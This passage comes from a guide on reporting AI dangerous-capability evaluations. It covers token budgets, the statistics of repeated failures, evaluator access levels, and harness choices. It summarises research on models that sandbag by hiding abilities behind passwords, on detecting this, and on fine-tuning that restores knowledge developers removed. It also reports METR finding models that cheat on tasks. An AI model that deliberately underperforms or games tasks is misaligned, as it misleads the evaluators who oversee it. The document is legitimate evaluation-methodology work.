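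- Turns: in one turn, the model acts and sees the result. A cap on turns can end an attempt that still has plenty of tokens left.
- Wall-clock limit: how long each attempt could run. Slow servers can use up this time without the model doing any more work.
- Total cost: the sum spent and the average per attempt, which readers can compare with what an attacker could afford. Prices change, so dollars don't replace token counts.
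- Who paid, and who set the rate limits: a rate limit caps how much an evaluator can send to the model in a given period. A developer that supplies free credits or sets the limits partly controls how hard the evaluator can look. ARC Prize, for instance, thanked OpenAI for credits that paid for additional testing.

OpenAI's playbook asks for all of these except the last. It also asks for the expected cost per successful solve where that applies.

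In the invented evaluation, the model's task is to take over a simulated company network in 20 steps. The evaluator could report the compute like this:

> The final checkpoint made 60 separate attempts at the task at its highest reasoning setting. Each attempt could use up to 20 million tokens (input, output and reasoning, including cached text) and 12 hours, with no limit on turns. Attempts cost $20 each on average, or $1,200 in total. The developer paid and let the evaluator run ten attempts at a time.

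Published statements often contain less. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the access OpenAI had provided but gave no token budget or cost. METR's general description of its method mentions a token and time limit for each run and a later check that the token budget was sufficient, but does not give the limit. The budget was probably not the largest source of uncertainty, since METR's estimate of the model's time horizon rose from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours if cheating was counted as success.

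### One score at one budget

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how a token limit can make an evaluation understate what a model can do. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on six hacking tasks that would each take an expert about eight hours or more, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The model solved five of them every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time.

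A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens, and in tests for dangerous capabilities those are often the tasks that matter most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and hacking tasks and compared its token count with the time a skilled human would need. The two rose roughly in proportion, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

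A low cap can still be reasonable. AISI keeps the 2.5 million limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and says that scores under this limit understate what models can do. The limit is enough for a controlled comparison, provided nobody cites the score as the most a model can do.

Models are harder to compare when their token budgets differ. METR's estimate of about 1.5 hours for o3 was well above the 54 minutes it gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reader noticed that o3 appeared to have a limit of 16 million tokens and Claude only 2 million, and asked how Claude would do with more. A METR employee replied that METR had chosen the 2 million limit to be high enough not to hold models back, and that earlier agents had stopped improving well before reaching it. The employee mostly did not expect a larger budget to help, but conceded that the limit might be out of date.

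The reply is plausible, since AISI later found that older models gain less from extra tokens. But if an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, a limit of 2 million may be low enough to affect a model with a 54-minute horizon. METR could have settled the question by running Claude again with 16 million tokens, or by reporting how many of its runs hit the limit. Unequal budgets do no harm if neither holds the model back, but readers who see only the two horizons have no reason to ask whether one did.

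### The cyber-range study

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used two ranges built for the study. One requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The study tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, at several token budgets.

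Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

The 59% appears to be a relative gain. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps on the corporate network, and a 59% increase would bring that to 15.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an average of 16 for the same model with up to 100 million tokens. In absolute terms, the model went from completing about 31% of the steps to about 50%.

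GPT-4o, the oldest model, averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. The best single run by any of the seven models completed 22 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, though it later put the total at 20 hours. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

There is less evidence for the largest token budgets. According to AISI's post on Mythos Preview, AISI ran three of the models 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens but only five times each with up to 100 million. It did not run GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 10 million. It is therefore clear that larger budgets help, but uncertain how much they help any one model.

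Results from later models show how much a lower token cap could have concealed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate attack, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens. A newer checkpoint completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. No model finished the corporate attack on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have accurately reported that the model never took over the network.

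These networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models. The results show how strongly performance depends on the budget, but they don't show that the same budget would be enough against a well-defended company.

### Where more compute helps less

Larger budgets may help more in hacking than in most fields, because a model can usually tell whether an attack worked and try something else. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of raising the budget for six models on five benchmarks in other fields. The last column below gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

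| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
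| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks trivial mainly because the budget rose by little more than a third. Relative to the budget increase, it was larger than the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models barely improved even with 625 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

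*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) also found diminishing returns. It gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. All four were still improving at the end, but by then each extra token added less than it would have in a fresh attempt. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success at hacking tasks rose with spending, but the best score on a test of defensive investigation came from a model that spent relatively little.

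*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports a stronger contrary result, with performance reaching a plateau in longer runs across ten leading models. The study left out methods such as compaction, which AISI used in its tests, so the harness may partly explain the difference.

### How to check for a plateau

An evaluator can't assume that its own test resembles any of these, so it should run the model at several budgets and plot the scores. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the result is a lower bound.

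One set of long runs can supply the whole curve. The evaluator records how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, and counts it as a failure at any smaller budget. Budgets should rise by a constant multiple, such as 5, 10 and 20 million, because gains tend to follow the logarithm of the budget. McFadyen and colleagues then measure the slope at the top of the range:

slope = [score at the full budget − score at half the budget] / log₁₀ 2

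The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything under 1 point as weak remaining growth.

In the invented evaluation, no attempt succeeded at any budget, so a plot of the success rate would be flat at zero. That looks like a plateau but may only mean that the model never got far enough to finish, so the evaluator also recorded how many of the 20 steps each attempt completed. The average was 6 steps (30%) by 5 million tokens, 8 (40%) by 10 million and 10 (50%) by 20 million. Between 10 and 20 million tokens, the slope is (50 − 40) / 0.301, or about 33 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The evaluator should report the 10 steps as a lower bound and say that it stopped at 20 million tokens while the average was still rising.

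Flat curves for partial progress need interpretation too, because models can level off for different reasons. In McFadyen and colleagues' test on the corporate cyber range, two of five models had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while the newer Mythos Preview had little left to complete.

With few attempts, the 1-point threshold is too fine to rely on. A single success among 60 attempts would produce a slope of 5.5 points if it came in the last doubling of the budget. An evaluator should report the number of attempts with the slope, and preferably an error range.

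Curves from shortened runs can also mislead, because a model that is told its token budget may pace itself. METR told its models how many tokens they had left. Its curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, yet new runs with four times as many tokens barely changed the result. If evaluators have the resources, a few new runs at a much higher limit are better evidence than the curve's slope alone.

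Even if performance plateaus as single attempts get longer, it may still improve when the same tokens are divided among several attempts. On HealthBench, where longer runs barely helped, McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten attempts and counted a success if any of them reached a set score. The success rate rose from 50% to 78%. But more attempts are not always better. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues found that splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. A statement should include how the evaluator divided the budget and limit any claim of a plateau to that arrangement.

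A plateau in last year's model is also a poor reason to skip checking whether more compute would help this year's. METR staff expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, to level off as they took more samples from models of the time, such as o1-preview, but joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the scores never did. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some newer models keep improving with more compute than they ever used on a task in training, which makes tests for dangerous capabilities much harder.

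The main objection to this is cost. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, single attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. But an evaluation needs many tasks and repeats, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens. Evaluators can save money by no longer repeating tasks whose results are already clear. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a tool for this, which cut between 57% and 97% of the planned trials in nine validation settings without changing the overall conclusions. The tool samples more cautiously when success rates are close to zero, because a single success could then overturn a null result.

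### What 60 failures rule out

Sixty failures in a row do not show that the model's success rate is zero. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose for now that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The chance that all 60 fail is (1 − p)^60. To find the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

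(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the true rate were any higher, the evaluator would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. The 4.9% is an upper bound, and the true rate may well be zero. But a reader concerned about safety should consider what the bound would allow. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 4.9% and k at 50, this comes to about 92%. With a cost of c per attempt, the expected cost per success is:

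c / p = $20 / 0.0487 ≈ $410

Paying for all 50 attempts in advance would cost $1,000, but stopping at the first success would cost about $410 on average. So an evaluator could see the model fail 60 times and still be unable to rule out that an attack would succeed for a few hundred dollars.

The bound is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts, so after a run of failures, the lowest cost per success consistent with the evidence is about a third of what the evaluator spent. Bringing the bound below 1% would take 299 attempts and nearly $6,000, and would show only that a success costs more than about $2,000 on average. A misuse actor with hundreds of thousands of dollars could easily afford that. To rule out success by such an actor, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as repeated failure at much easier steps that the attack depends on.

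When a model sometimes succeeds, the evaluator can calculate the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI and the security company Irregular found that on difficult tasks, this cost first fell and then rose as they increased the budget. Very small budgets produce almost no successes, and with very large ones the evaluator keeps spending on runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is roughly what an efficient attacker would pay, but a model with a larger budget may still solve tasks that it can't solve with the budget that minimizes this cost.

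### When attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. This assumption often fails when an evaluator pools different tasks. METR found that on tasks taking a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If attempts on the mixed third succeed half the time, the overall success rate is 50%, and the formula gives a 98% chance of at least one success in six attempts. The real figure would be about 66%, because repeated attempts don't help on tasks the model never solves.

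Pooling can also make a null result look stronger than it is. If the evaluator had spread its 60 attempts evenly over ten networks, the six failures on each would leave an upper bound of 39% for that network. The pooled 4.9% bound would then be weak evidence about the network the model was best able to attack.

Attempts at the same task can also share a fault. If a broken tool blocks the attack at step 11, all 60 attempts will fail there, and the last 59 will add little information. An attacker with a working tool would have quite different odds. An attacker can also learn from failures and change the prompt, which raises the chance of success on later attempts. But against a real company, the first failure might alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder.

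Repeated attempts help an attacker only if someone can recognise the one that worked. That is easy when the goal is to control a network, but much harder when 50 attempts produce 50 different laboratory procedures and each takes weeks to test. In such cases, c should include the cost of checking, which may far exceed the cost of the tokens.

Even if the attempts are independent, the 4.9% bound applies only to the checkpoint, reasoning setting, prompts and tools the evaluator tested, with at most 20 million tokens per attempt. The model in the invented evaluation was still making progress when its tokens ran out, so its success rate with 100 million tokens per attempt could be well above 4.9% despite the 60 failures.

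## State what version of the model was provided and whether it could be fine-tuned

Readers would learn very little from the 60 failures in the invented evaluation if the model had refused to attack the network or a safety filter had blocked its commands. A larger token budget would not have fixed either problem. A statement therefore needs to describe the model version the developer supplied and what the developer let the evaluator do with it.

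### The access ladder

An evaluator's access can range from the public interface to the model's weights. For each level of access, the table shows what an evaluator can test that they couldn't at the previous level, and what remains uncertain after a null result if they lack that access.

| Access | What the evaluator can newly test | What a null result without it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface, filters on | What a normal user can get from the product | Whether the safeguards work in the product as sold |
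| Filters off | Answers that the filters would have blocked | The model may have produced a dangerous answer that a filter removed |
| Helpful-only model | Harmful tasks that the ordinary version declines | The model may have refused rather than failed |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model tried, misread the task or gave up | Deliberate underperformance may look like inability |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to an answer it did not give | Correct answers may be too rare to turn up in the sample |
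| Fine-tuning | What the model can do after training on the task | Training may bring out abilities that prompts do not reach, or add new ones |
| Full access to weights | The model's internal activity, and any method of training | Some abilities may resist ordinary fine-tuning |

Filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers. Refusals come from the model's own training, so they remain when the developer turns the filters off, and they can hide much of what the model can do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. It scored zero on long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it beat the experts' baseline of about 20%.

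A helpful-only version is a fair substitute only if it is as capable as the original. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals while keeping general performance intact, though this took some adjustment. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a model trained against open refusals may still answer badly. Running both versions on harmless tasks would reveal a general loss of ability, but not such selective underperformance.

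Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, though an interface may show only a summary. With the full text, an evaluator can often tell a refusal from a genuine failure. But reasoning that shows no sign of deliberate underperformance doesn't prove that the model performed as well as it could. Taylor and colleagues studied models trained directly to underperform, which can do so without writing any reasoning about it.

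Token probabilities are the chances that a model assigns to each possible next token. If a model gives a correct one-word answer 1% of the time, an evaluator who draws 60 samples has about a 55% chance of never seeing it, but one who can see the probabilities can read off the 1% directly. This helps most with short answers. It helps less with a task like a network attack, which can succeed in too many ways for an evaluator to learn much from the probability of any one token.

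Developers don't always grant access in the order shown in the table. For example, an evaluator may be able to read the full reasoning of a model that still refuses requests. A statement should therefore record whether the evaluator had each kind of access, rather than only the highest step reached.

### Three access levels

In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels:

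- AL1 covers queries to the model, with the option of turning filters off, as well as earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the model's reasoning. The paper suggests it for minor updates and low-risk models.
- AL2 adds token probabilities, control over how the model picks its next token, the filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data without content filtering. It might suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
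- AL3 adds full access to activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output). The evaluator can also choose the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. This level might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

Higher levels also include more information about the model, and AL3 includes more time. Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to the EU code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and treat AL1 as the minimum under the code.

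That minimum looks too low for a full risk assessment because it leaves out fine-tuning, which the code lists as an elicitation method. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code's examples of adequate access also include activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities). These are only examples, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that meeting one of the code's standards may not be enough to comply. Still, an evaluator with AL1 access would struggle to claim the state-of-the-art elicitation that the code requires.

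The labels also do not yet have fixed definitions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts a model's raw reasoning in AL2. If a statement lists only "AL1 access", readers may therefore not know whether the evaluator saw the reasoning.

### Evidence that training recovers hidden abilities

To test whether fine-tuning can reveal an ability that prompts miss, researchers need models known to have a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

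On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked other kinds, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

The models were small by current standards, and a lock added late in training may be unusually easy to remove. To check the second concern, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny models that were locked from the start. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, though it took two to four times as much data.

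*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with other methods on models of this type and recommended fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that the earlier study found prompting could also recover hidden abilities in some cases, but that only fine-tuning worked for code generation.

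Taylor and colleagues, at AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a blind test that was closer to an evaluator's real position. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which hid abilities, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team first spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models. That is about 20 person-days, more than the 15 spent on the final checkpoint in the invented evaluation. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the models that hid abilities and wrongly flagging all three that hid nothing. It then had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations. It caught the model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

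The result of two out of five may understate the value of fine-tuning access, because the team had to judge whether each model was hiding something, which is harder than measuring what a model can do. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding it. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove concealment. This ambiguity matters less in a test for dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator mainly wants to know how well the model can perform.

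Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight removal methods to a version of Llama 3 that scored 70% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. Its score fell to between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised the score to at most 39%. For seven of the eight methods, attacks that changed the model's weights or activations restored it to between 57% and 71%. Fine-tuning was especially effective, often within 16 training steps. The eighth method held the score to 36% but badly damaged the model's fluency.

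Some of this gain could be new learning, since the fine-tuning data included biology papers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether training has revealed an ability the model still had or taught it again. The distinction matters for judging whether a developer's removal method worked, but much less for judging what an attacker with the weights could do.

Le and colleagues found in August 2026 that evaluators can sometimes get the same result without training, if they can edit activations. They compared a model's activations when it answered honestly with those when it underperformed, which gave them a direction v, and then changed the activations h as follows:

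h → h − (h · v)v + tv

The edit replaces the current value along v with t, the value from honest answers. Across 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. In the model studied most closely, performance stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way towards t, then rose sharply. This helps explain why earlier attempts that only nudged the activations had failed.

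The method also did well on two of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but recovered only 44% of the gap on a third. It failed on models with circuit-breaking, a defence that diverts the activations each time the model runs. The method needs a few examples of honest behaviour. Researchers who set the password can easily produce these, but an evaluator who doesn't know what triggers the underperformance may find that much harder.

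### Where fine-tuning failed or added little

The quality of the demonstrations can limit what fine-tuning recovers. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as demonstrations, the locked models ended up better than the weaker model but often well below their hidden level, however many examples were used. This is a serious problem for tests of expert skills, because the evaluator may not have anyone who can demonstrate the task well enough.

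Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model's own successful attempts. It recovered most of the hidden performance on code but did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one. In that case, the model produced too few correct answers to reward.

Training on the wrong tasks can also fail. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered little hidden capability by training on a type of problem they had never locked. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that sandbagging persisted whether they trained the model against refusals or on demonstrations of tasks where it was already performing as well as it could.

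Sometimes a model may have little hidden capability for fine-tuning to recover. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues used the company's own reinforcement learning methods to try to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. In biology, they trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. It improved substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing. It still fell short of experts at correcting protocols, and scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's internal biology tests.

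In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking challenges made almost no difference. The small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model never completed a simulated network attack without hints. Demonstrations from a stronger model, and choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. The original model had not refused any of the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

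OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the trained model had not reached OpenAI's "High" danger level in either field. This null result is stronger than one from prompting alone, but it does not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their harnesses simple. The result is also weak evidence about newer models, which may have much more hidden ability for training to recover.

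### What to report about fine-tuning

"We fine-tuned the model" could mean training on one example or a project costing more than a million dollars. A statement should therefore include:

- Method: whether the evaluator trained the model on demonstrations or by rewarding success, and whether it could choose the loss function.
- Data: who produced it, how many examples there were, and how closely they resembled the test. Examples taken from the test itself would inflate the score.
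- Compute: the number of training runs and steps, the cost, and who paid.
- Content checks: whether the developer screened the training data, and what it rejected. A filter that removes hazardous examples may remove exactly those that the test needs.
- Version: which checkpoint the evaluator trained, and whether it was already helpful-only.

The statement should also distinguish between the rights the developer offered, those the evaluator used, and those the developer refused. If the evaluator was allowed to fine-tune the model but didn't have time, the developer may need to give longer access next time. If the developer refused, the statement should give the reason. If the evaluator never asked, the statement shouldn't imply that the developer refused. Evaluators automatically have the right to fine-tune a model with open weights, but this adds nothing to a test unless they use it.

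In the invented evaluation, the statement could read:

> The company turned off its safety filters for both checkpoints but did not provide a helpful-only version. The staff could read the model's full reasoning and found no refusals in the 60 attempts. They had no access to token probabilities, activations or weights. They asked to fine-tune the final checkpoint on their own data, and the company refused on security grounds.

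This makes refusals an unlikely explanation for the 60 failures, but a few demonstrations might still have taken the model past the 10 steps it averaged.

Fine-tuning results can be relevant even if a developer's customers can't fine-tune the model. They don't show what the product lets an ordinary user do today, but users keep finding new prompts, and some may bring out abilities that the evaluator's prompts missed. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt-based attack, so it can serve as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their abilities, but accepts that nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough.

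### What companies said about access in 2025

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute twice asked AI companies about the deepest access they had given any outside evaluator before release. In the July survey, the options ranged from the ordinary interface, to access with filters turned off, to a helpful-only model, to fine-tuning "without safety gatekeeping" and direct access to activations or weights. According to the institute, three companies answered that survey. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five took part in the next one, published on 2 December.

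| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helpful-only model | Helpful-only model |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI in July) | Filters off | Helpful-only model |
| xAI | No outside testing before release | Helpful-only model |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | Filters off |
| Anthropic | No answer | Level not stated |

No company reported letting anyone fine-tune a model or access its internals. The question was about the deepest access given to anyone, so other evaluators of the same model may have had less. The answers cover only one model per company in each survey, so they don't rule out deeper access to other models.

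Charnock and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which OpenAI allowed outsiders to do supervised fine-tuning on custom data, but they found no case of outside evaluators piloting full white-box access, as in AL3, on a closed model.

Newer answers may not exist for some companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), only five of nine companies completed the institute's 2026 survey, and xAI was one of the four that did not.

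### Security objections and possible remedies

Companies worry that deeper access could expose their trade secrets or the model itself. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Leaked fine-tuning data could help attackers, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies might also carry know-how from one to another. Hurel and colleagues add the risks of stolen login details and of access that continues after the work ends. Google supported their project, but they also consulted 39 experts from government, industry and civil society.

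These risks are easier to manage for fine-tuning than for direct access to weights, because evaluators can send training data through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Some companies already sell this service; Charnock and colleagues cite GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends that evaluators get fine-tuning access whenever users have it. Evaluators would still need fewer content checks than ordinary customers, but temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements can help manage the added risk. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading companies.

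Full access is harder to provide. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests interfaces that let evaluators run any analysis without copying the weights, and secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments. But Charnock and colleagues say such privacy-preserving tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the company's offices, but considered this unfeasible in 2025. METR and Redwood Research's 2026 visit to OpenAI shows that on-site work is possible, though they could not query the model.

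A developer that still refuses to let an evaluator fine-tune its model can do the training itself and let the evaluator review it. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss-120b and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which would exclude lengthy data collection. Such a review can find weaknesses in the developer's method without exposing the weights, but the evaluator has to rely on the developer to do the training properly. The statement should say that the developer did the training and describe any limits it placed on the review.

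## Describe the tools and the prompting work

An evaluator that isn't allowed to fine-tune a model can still change almost everything around it, including the tools, harness and prompts. These choices can double a score. They are also easy to report, because a careful evaluator already has them in its code and logs.

### Which tools the model had

In early guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) set a minimum for agent tests. The model should be able to reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window (the text it can take in at once). METR called its recommendations informed guesses. Most current agent harnesses meet this minimum, so readers learn very little from the phrase "standard agent tools". A statement should specify whether the model could run code and browse the web, and name any specialist software it had.

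The statement should also list the tools the evaluator withheld. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes both what the model was given and what it was denied. For a set of hacking challenges, the model had a Linux machine with common attack tools installed. For CVE-Bench, a test built from real flaws in web applications, OpenAI withheld the applications' source code, so the model had to probe them from outside. This is realistic for an attack on private software. But many web applications are open source, and attackers can read their code, so a model's failure without the code is weaker evidence about those attacks.

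Evaluators often cut off internet access too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this when a test doesn't need the internet, because models sometimes look up the answers. But real attackers have internet access, so the restriction can hide part of what a model could do for them. A statement should give the reason for each important restriction, so that readers can judge whether the restriction would apply outside the test.

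For the harness, the most important details are how it handles memory and errors:

- What happens when the context window fills up: the harness may drop the oldest text, summarise it, or rely on notes the model chose to keep.
- Whether the model's private reasoning carries over from one action to the next.
- How often the harness retries a failed command or a lost connection, and whether the model sees the error.
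- Any rules in the prompts about which methods the model may use.

The last item can change a result considerably. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, and it believes that harness prompts and exact task wording can affect such rates. Because METR's estimate for that model depended mostly on how it counted cheating, it would help readers to see the rules the model had to follow.

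### How much a harness can change a score

GPT-5.5's system card reports that the model passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated networks (93%). Compaction helped, but the card doesn't compare results with and without it. Even with that comparison, the pass rate could hide much of the improvement, because one success in 16 trials counts as a pass. A harness that raised the success rate per trial from 10% to 40% would raise the chance of a pass only from about 81% to almost 100%.

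OpenAI measured the effect of a similar change on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. When OpenAI turned on compaction and let the model keep its private reasoning between actions, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. These figures don't show how much compaction contributed by itself.

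OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers later found a large effect with a newer model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used the two features. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings with the standard harness, but were at least 96.7% at every setting with the other. An evaluator who only raised the reasoning setting would have missed a much larger gain from better memory.

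A change of harness had a similar effect on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that compares agents on shared benchmarks, first ran the models in its own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then showed the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a harness built on Claude Code. The HAL team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

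| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 appeared to be worse than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but its score almost doubled in Claude Code. The HAL team was unsure why. Anthropic's newer models may work especially well with Anthropic's own harness, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

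Cost did not indicate which harness was better. According to HAL's results pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, the model cost about $87 to run in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent. These costs exclude discounts for cached text, so the real difference may be larger or smaller.

In METR's February comparison, however, Opus 4.5 did about as well in ReAct as in Claude Code. The tasks were different, and ReAct may have been a better starting point than CORE-Agent. Readers therefore can't correct a score from a "simple harness" by adding a standard number of points. The evaluator has to try at least two harnesses and report the score from each.

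Some organisations already do something like this. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. ARC Prize now reports labelled results from both of its harnesses. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, gives the success rate of whichever harness performed best. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepts that different developers' models may need different settings, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

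### How to report the prompting work

Someone has to write the prompts, adapt the harness and find out why runs fail. This work is harder to report than a list of tools, but a few facts cover most of it:

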